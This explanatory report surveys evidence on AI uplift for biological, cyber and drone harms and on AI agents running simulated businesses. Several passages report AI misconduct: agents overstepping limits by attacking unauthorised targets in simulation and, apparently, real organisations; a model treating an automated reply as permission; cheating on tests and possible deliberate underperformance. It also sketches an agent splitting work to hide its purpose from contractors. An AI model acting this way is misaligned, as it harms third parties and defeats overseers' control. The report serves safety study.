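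Screening began as a voluntary practice. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes how it became the subject of executive and legislative action in the United States, with parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty because foreign manufacturers want American customers. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026).

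They got part of what they wanted on November 5, when the White House issued a new national policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order above a short minimum length, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. New machines must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards and test suppliers with mock attacks. Researchers who break the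 rules can lose funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The government can enforce it only through federal funding, so private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. NTI wants Congress to close this gap by merging two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier.

Several scientists raised further problems with the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which cites an article in Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it doesn't apply to benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have the money for so much work in so short a time. These objections concern coverage and enforcement, and none of them is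 a reason to think that screening fails when a supplier does it properly.

AI could make screening harder. In October 2025, researchers reported in Science that AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade some screening software in computer tests. They hadn't shown that the altered proteins would be dangerous, and the screening companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared. Defenders found the flaw first, which is encouraging, but the episode also shows why suppliers need to keep their screening software updated.

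The coverage and quality of screening both need to improve a lot. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry met both targets, some suppliers would still let a dangerous order through, so Sentinel Bio also wants bad actors to be unable to tell which suppliers those are. In the earlier model, this uncertainty makes each retry risky.

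### Can a language model teach laboratory work?

The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

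Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Neither group received a protocol or any training in techniques beyond safety. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

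The main measure was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

This result is weaker evidence of no uplift than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. With the low rates they saw, they estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

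Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a 26% reduction to more than a doubling, so it includes no effect. The estimated probability that access helps is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few participants finished, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

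The AI group also made more partial progress. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, all except finishing the DNA assembly.

A real project would be harder than the trial, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, left out buying materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using language models, the models are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. The trial is therefore a good measure of how much mid-2025 chatbots helped beginners, but a poor estimate of the worst that current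 agents could do.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

One explanation for why the models helped so little is that text can't teach manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another in the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. A computer can solve both problems. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones.

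| Stage reached by the AI group | Participants | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Assembled the DNA correctly | 12 | 41% |

Multiplying the four measured shares gives 12 out of 77, or about 16%. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the hands-on work, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably optimistic, because people who followed bad advice may also have been worse at the hands-on work. Still, wrong answers from the models could account for a large part of the failure.

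Rodriguez and colleagues, from the research organisation SecureBio and RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. This is reasonable, but more than half of the people who reached the hands-on step would still fail there, and no published trial has yet repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

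### The argument from tacit knowledge

The view that written instructions aren't enough to build a weapon is older than language models. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American nuclear weapons designers to argue that much of the designers' skill was judgement, which they passed on by working together. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if a whole generation stopped designing such weapons, its successors would partly have to reinvent them. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argued that state bioweapons programmes with ample money and qualified scientists progressed slowly because the necessary knowledge was spread across teams, and secrecy and poor management kept people from sharing it.

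The standard example outside government is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. It was rich, had trained scientists, and spent years on biological weapons without causing any known deaths with them. The subway attack, which killed 13 people, used a chemical weapon. The cult's record supports the case that money and scientific training aren't enough to build an effective biological weapon. But relying on that case is risky, because the cult still found another route to mass harm.

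*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues against treating all practical skill as one obstacle. It distinguishes between expert judgement that could be written down but usually isn't, bodily skill such as a steady hand, and knowledge that a team holds together. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without. Learning to follow a long protocol and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adjust a protocol to local conditions or diagnose undocumented failures can take years. The paper argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the skills that people learn quickly.

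Hong and colleagues' data fit part of this. They had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on skills people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. But very few participants completed the whole sequence. Eight weeks of half-days may have been too short, in which case the trial measured the pace of learning more than a fixed barrier. The disagreement is about whether a dangerous project needs expert judgement at some step or only patience, and a public trial can't settle that for real weapons.

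AI could weaken the barrier in three ways. The first is coaching, which chatbots did not do very effectively in 2025. About 60% of the AI group uploaded photographs for the models to examine, but neither uploading photographs nor using the models more predicted success at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual work better by watching it. The second is diagnosis, which is more promising because current models do well on written troubleshooting questions. However, a novice has to notice and describe the relevant details before a model can explain a failure.

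The third way is to hire someone who already has the skill. An agent with money could look for a technician or a contract laboratory and divide the work so that no contractor saw its purpose. This would avoid years of learning, but the people hired could ask questions, refuse or report what they had seen. A project that needed expert judgement throughout would also be hard to divide this way. Ouagrham-Gormley's point about knowledge held by teams applies here too, because hiring several specialists doesn't make them work well together.

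### Laboratories in which AI directs robots

Liu and colleagues had an OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, write scripts for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid. In three laboratory experiments, the robot followed the scripts and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Code can therefore replace some of the manual skill that novices struggle to acquire, at least for routine steps on a machine that someone has already set up and stocked.

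OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, went further in 2026 by connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds of experiments, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a standard protein, and the cost of the ingredients fell by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. This tested more than the model's ability to give advice, because it could learn from each round. But it was improving a process that already worked, a machine could measure the target, and people still had to keep the laboratory running.

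Robots in other jobs have similar limits. According to a summary alongside Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, Anthropic's index of robot abilities found that robots can do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of them. A weapons maker might not care about cost, but reliability in an improvised workshop would matter, and a robot that works only in a prepared setting doesn't provide it.

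Automated laboratories that take outside customers also create a new opportunity for checks, because their operators know who is paying and can review each experiment before the machines run it. If the operators do this, these laboratories are easier to supervise than a private one. As AI agents begin to order experiments directly, screening those orders may become as important as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

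### Testing, production and delivery

There is far less public evidence about the last stages. AI can help design tests, analyse measurements and adjust a production process, as the Ginkgo experiment shows for an ordinary protein. But simulations are only as accurate as their data, and physical tests of a weapon are dangerous and hard to hide. A production process that works for small amounts may also fail for larger ones, which require more equipment, space and workers.

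Some kinds of harm don't require producing a large quantity. The 2001 letter attacks in the United States caused 22 infections and five deaths, and led to 32,000 people being put on preventive antibiotics. Decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. An attacker who accepts a smaller effect can skip a stage that would stop a larger project, so multiplying the probabilities of completing every stage overstates the protection.

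Police, intelligence services, inspectors and public health agencies provide the checks at these stages. Gronvall argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. RAND recommends several layers of safeguards, from restricting access to AI and screening precursors to detecting and responding to misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. In November the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of its job is to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

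### Nuclear weapons and armed drones

For nuclear weapons, the main bottleneck is fissile material. Producing it takes large, specialised facilities, which inspectors and intelligence services watch for and a language model can't replace. AI might help a state that already has such facilities with engineering or calculation. It helps a small group much less, however good the AI's answers are.

Drones are nearly the opposite case. Anyone can buy one, and much of the difficulty lies in the software that lets it act without a pilot. Drone-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a company that tries out AI agents in real-world settings, measures how well AI models can write part of that software. The models must program a small, unarmed drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the task into building a map from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between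 rooms, recognising the person from a photograph, and following them. It compared the models' programs in simulation with ones its own staff had written with the help of coding agents.

Andon Labs tested 15 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's programs on four of the five parts in at least one of ten runs, but on only three parts on average. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the staff's program did. But it couldn't get from room to room by itself, because errors in its map carried over into later steps. In one flight, it steered the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

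The results show some ability to carry out autonomous surveillance indoors, at low speed and in a single office layout. They don't cover crowds, outdoor flight, resistance from the person being followed or the use of force. The aerospace engineer Holder's DroneBench, a different benchmark with almost the same name, tests whether models can build the control software itself. He reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could develop a working flight controller.

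Anthropic and Andon Labs call map-building the missing piece and expect the whole task to become feasible once a model can build maps. Their expectation is more plausible here than for laboratory work. An agent can rerun a simulated flight many times without buying anything or alerting anyone, so a bottleneck in software may disappear much faster than one in the laboratory.

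## Dangerous software

Software is the dangerous artefact that an autonomous system comes closest to being able to complete alone. An attack program is software that breaks into computers, steals from them or stops them working, and an agent can design, write, test and send one entirely on a computer. With a drone, an agent can rehearse the flight in simulation, but someone still has to supply the drone.

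| Stage | Attack program | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | A computer, a connection and access to a model | Controlled materials from suppliers that may refuse |
| Production | Writing code | Skilled laboratory work |
| Extra copies | Almost free | More equipment, space and labour |
| Testing | Often minutes, on a private copy of the target's software | Days or weeks, and dangerous |
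| Delivery | Over a network | Physical |

The speed of testing greatly affects how long it takes to succeed. Suppose each attempt at a step has an independent 10% chance of working. After 44 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99% (1 − 0.9^44). Done one after another, those attempts take a little over seven hours at ten minutes each, but about 20 months at two weeks each. A failed program also tends to produce an error message, which can help improve the next attempt.

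The agent still has to reach its target, and it can't always make a private copy of a particular company's network to practise on. Defenders may also notice the agent.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested these abilities since 2023. Many of its early tests were puzzles in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such puzzles are too simple and unrealistic to test advanced systems well, and that they barely represent defenders who monitor a network. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through.

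One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company. The agent starts with access to the network, explores it and moves between machines until it has taken over the whole network. The attack takes 32 steps, and a person would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| Model, in 2026 tests | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
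|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not reported |

The last two results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises an earlier report, in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, a difference of one means little, and even the difference between three and six could be luck.

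A small gain in reliability could also explain it. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to get each one right about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% to finish six.

The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

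Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run network because they had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalize an agent for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

### The trend in cyber tasks

AISI measures the trend on a separate set of shorter tasks. Its measure is similar to METR's time horizon but uses an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its length at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second.

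Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks (eight hours or more) on every attempt, so the task set could no longer put an upper limit on its ability.

Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate of the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate doesn't depend on one unusual model. The human times are less certain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which understates what the newest models can do.

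### A harder network

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy had much stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike The Last Ones, had no planted route for the agent to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

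Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported on December 2 that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier cyber ranges.

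Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. It had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. An error in the set-up also gave the models a head start. AISI's researchers, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, said the models began with more access to internal systems than intended, though without login details. The next version of the range will test one starting point outside the network and one inside.

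The most important of these is probably that nobody responded to alarms. An agent in Zero Energy lost only time when an experiment failed, but on a watched network a failed experiment could expose the whole attack. Security staff can therefore make retries dangerous, much as the risk of arrest does for a team building a physical weapon.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* noted that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the challenges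 in the hardest category in tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware.

### Unrequested attacks in simulation

In Zero Energy, AISI told the models to attack. In September 2026, it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack, and described the test in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The researchers asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation, and they switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Other language models simulated everything GPT-6 Astra encountered, so no action reached a real system.

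GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI ran fewer tests on it. The behaviour became much less common when AISI specified that anything not listed was off limits, so unclear instructions were part of the cause. They weren't the whole cause, because the model's reasoning often acknowledged the limits before it went beyond them, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

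GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission was not a safeguard here, because the reply was the same whatever the model asked to do.

These percentages combine capability with propensity:

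P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

A rate of 29.2% could come from a model that attempts an attack in 30% of runs and nearly always succeeds. It could also come from a model that attempts one in 60% of runs and succeeds about half the time. The second model could succeed in about twice as many runs if its skill improved, even if it attempted no more attacks. GPT-5.5's zero might reflect either restraint or a lack of skill. Zero Energy provides evidence about skill, but the rate of attempts has to be tested separately.

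Even then, no single test can establish how prone a model is to overstep. In OpenAI's own evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time in another set of AISI tests. Each test measured a different kind of overstepping in a different setting, so a buyer who saw only one could easily choose the wrong model.

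AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September result. A model that detects signs of a simulation might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because its actions seem to have no real consequences. Still, similar incidents have happened outside simulations. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and AISI found that agents in one of its own routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

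Screening customers for malicious intent would not have prevented the simulated attacks, because the user's request was harmless. The agent chose the harmful step on its own to complete the job.

### What carries over to physical weapons

An agent that can find its own way through a hardened network has some skills that any weapons project needs. It can make a plan and revise it, keep working for many hours, and work out why something failed. These skills would also help with the digital parts of a biological project, such as design, data analysis and writing code for laboratory robots.

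Debugging skill transfers less well to laboratory work than planning or persistence does. In software, an error message often points to the fault, and the agent can change one line and run the program again. A failed cell culture may have a dozen possible causes, and each new test takes days. The agent also needs materials and someone to carry out the tests, which skill with software doesn't provide.

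The latest ratings support this distinction. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cyber attack but only High in biology and chemistry. (It is also the first model OpenAI has released at its High level for AI self-improvement.) On the tests for the High biology level, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra, even though it solved Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time. It improved slightly on the harder biology tests. thezvi worries that models may be underperforming on purpose, so the scores aren't conclusive, but they give no sign that biological ability rises along with cyber ability.

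Better attack software could still help a physical project indirectly. Suppliers keep customer records and screen orders on computers, so a break-in could weaken those checks. That might make materials easier to obtain, but it wouldn't make the laboratory work any easier.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Software owners can use the same skills as attackers to find flaws in their software. OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Defenders have advantages because they can read their own code, test it before release and send one repair to every user.

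There is good evidence that AI can do this work. In an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, seven teams' AI systems searched software in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. They found 54 and repaired 43, at $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The systems used much weaker models than today's. More recently, several models found critical flaws in AISI's live systems, which it has since fixed. The UK Government has given departmental teams access to leading models to check their public code.

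The usual reply is that an attacker needs only one flaw. In the contest, 27 of the 70 flaws went unrepaired. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each of those 27, the chance of finding at least one would be about 94%. That estimate is probably too high, because flaws that one AI system misses may also be hard for another to find.

A stronger reply is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Someone has to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing and install it. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* explains that older industrial systems may be difficult to patch or unable to run modern protections. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, supports using AI for defence but warns that it cannot make up for unpatched systems. He adds that in a hospital or factory,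 the wrong automatic response can be as disruptive as an attack.

Recent attacks fit the second reply. The NCSC has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers exploited no new flaws, but they worked faster and more persistently, at low cost. Some used cheap open models, which anyone can download.

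Restricting the best models to trusted users gives defenders a short head start. In cyber tests, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A large software company can fix many flaws in that time, so it may well end up better off. A hospital with equipment it can't patch benefits much less from the delay, and the NCSC advises taking such systems offline.

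## How an AI-run company works in simulation

Unlike an attack program, which is finished once it works, a company has to keep working for years. Researchers mostly start testing whether AI agents can manage that in simulations, where a year of trading passes quickly and nobody loses real money.

### What a company has to do

Someone first has to choose what the company will sell and to whom. The company then has to build or buy its product, set prices, find customers, hire staff, keep accounts, handle complaints, and change its plans when they stop working. These tasks depend on each other. A low price raises sales, so the company has to order more stock, and a run of complaints may be the only sign that a supplier has started sending bad goods.

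Two simulations cover most of these functions. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts an agent in charge of a vending machine for a simulated year. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts one in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days.

| Function | Vending-Bench 2 | CEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business | Decided in advance | Decided in advance |
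| Building the product | None; the agent resells goods | Development spending and research projects |
| Buying | Finding wholesalers and bargaining by email | Computing capacity, advertising, market research |
| Pricing | A price for each item | Plans, usage limits and discounts |
| Selling | Depends on price, weather, season and day | Advertising, social media, negotiations with large customers |
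| Hiring | None | None; money buys development and support directly |
| Accounts | A bank balance and cash to collect | A database of 19 tables |
| Complaints | Demands for refunds | Support spending and replies on social media |
| Adapting | Late deliveries, suppliers that close | Rival products, changing tastes, economic cycles |

The most important gap is that the agent doesn't choose its business in either simulation, whereas Suleyman's test required the AI to devise its own product. Skyfall AI, a start-up that wants AI to run entire companies, also plans to skip this step by buying a small existing business. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), Skyfall's AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people would sign the purchase documents, set up the banking and file the taxes.

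### Dividing the work among agents

A single agent running a company soon produces more text than its model can take in at once. A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the software automatically drops all but the latest 69,000 tokens (fragments of words) from the agent's view, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. One way to handle this limit is to split the work between a supervising agent and several sub-agents.

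In an online lamp shop, for example, the supervising agent has the owner's goal and the latest sales figures. It sends a purchasing agent a short brief to restock the desk lamps for no more than $600. The purchasing agent searches for suppliers, exchanges twenty emails with them and reports back in a few lines. Other sub-agents answer customers, write advertisements and keep the books. All the agents can read the same stock list, ledger and notes, but the scaffold gives each one only the tools its job requires.

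The scaffold can also enforce the budget. If the $600 limit is only in the brief, a dishonest supplier might talk the agent into exceeding it, but a payment tool that rejects larger sums would still block the payment. If two sub-agents see the same $400 balance and each places a $300 order, the company is overdrawn even though both did their sums correctly. To prevent this, the ledger has to set money aside as soon as an agent commits to spending it.

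The purchasing agent might say in its short report that one supplier is the cheapest, at $11 a lamp, but leave out that the supplier wanted payment in advance and delivered late twice. The supervisor then orders all its Christmas stock there, which is sensible given what it has read. Longer reports would help, but they would fill up the supervisor's memory, which the sub-agents were meant to prevent. Saving the original emails helps only if the supervisor suspects there is something to look for.

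Simulation provides some evidence that an AI chief executive can fail to use information its company already has. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* by Yuyang Dai and colleagues, a model acts as chief executive and hears from agents in several roles. PulseAugur's automated summary of the paper lists relying too heavily on a single adviser and forgetting the company's history among the failures found.

An agent that works alone also has to pass information to its later self. In CEO-Bench, the software erases the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, keeping only its instructions and a notes file it can edit. This happens about 70 times in 500 days, so the agent soon loses anything it doesn't write down. Chen and colleagues chose this arrangement because the open-source scaffolds they tried first didn't manage memory reliably over such long runs. They also tried Anthropic's Claude Code and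 OpenAI's Codex, but agents using these coding scaffolds took far fewer steps per simulated day and did worse, perhaps because the scaffolds' instructions are written for software engineering.

### Surviving thousands of actions

Suppose an agent takes n actions, each has a chance e of being an error that would ruin the company, and the agent repairs a share r of those errors in time. If the errors are independent, the company's chance of surviving is

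P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent takes 3,000 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, and makes no repairs, P is about 5%. If it repairs 99% of the errors, P rises to about 97%. Over 6,000 actions, P is about 94% with the same repair rate and 0.2% without repairs. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured e or r for a real company.

An agent that repaired nothing would need to be right 99.999% of the time, instead of 99.9%, to match the 97%. It would have to make a hundred times fewer fatal errors in every kind of work, even in situations its developers never thought of. Recovery is usually easier to improve because one check can catch many kinds of error. For example, comparing the ledger with the bank balance every evening would reveal a mistyped order, a double payment or a theft.

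But if 10% of fatal errors are of a kind the checker can't recognise, P can't rise above about 74% over 3,000 actions, even if the checker catches all the others. A checker that is a copy of the model that made the mistake will probably miss the same kinds of error. Payments in Vending-Bench 2 are irreversible, so the agent also has to check before it pays. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had received an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

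Most business mistakes don't bankrupt a company by themselves, but they use up money it needs to survive the next one. In CEO-Bench, each agent started with $1 million, no customers and 34 tools, and the run ended if the company went bankrupt. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

| Manager | Bankrupt runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
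|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.4 million |
| Simple program without a language model | Not reported | $15.8 million |

Only three models finished any run above $1 million, and all three also went bankrupt at least once. The three models that never went bankrupt (Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6) always ended with less money than they started with. Chen and colleagues used the same random seed in every run, so chance events in the market were largely the same each time. The differences between runs of the same model therefore probably came mostly from its own choices.

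Whether GPT-5.6 Sol is a good manager therefore depends on the investor. It averaged about $3.8 million, counting its two bankruptcies as zero. An investor with a hundred such companies might be happy with that, but someone with their savings in one of them would be much less happy. Three runs are also too few to estimate the risk reliably.

The simple program set fixed prices, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. It beat every agent, but the comparison is unfair because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the program in the simulator and reported the best, while the agents had to learn about the market as they ran the company. Still, the result shows that a steady, simple plan could have made more money than any of the agents did.

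The more successful agents forecast their cash more accurately and aimed their spending at particular customers. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for specific groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs. Claude Fable 5 also kept revising its strategy until late in the run, while Claude Opus 4.7 settled early into cutting costs and waiting. These are correlations across a handful of models, so they don't prove that copying these habits would produce similar profits.

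### A year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a simpler business and has a longer record of scores. Andon Labs tells the agent that it is Charles Paxton, an AI manager at a firm called Vendings and Stuff, and gives it $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. The location costs $2 a day. If the agent misses that payment for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. The fee alone would use up an idle agent's $500 in 250 days, and the simulation also charges agents for the text they write.

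The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them, bargains and pays. The goods arrive at a storage space, and the agent uses tools to move them into the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or promise one thing and deliver another. Even the honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries run late, and a trusted supplier may close without warning. Customers can write at any time to demand refunds.

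The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Stock left in the machine doesn't count. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Model | When reported | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 | 9% |
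| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 | 26% |

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark, identifies the latest leader. The best score has roughly tripled in a year, though some of the increases are smaller than they look. Inc. Russia reported Claude Opus 5's score as a new record, but it was only $245 above Claude Opus 4.7's, and Andon Labs gives margins above $1,000 for both models.

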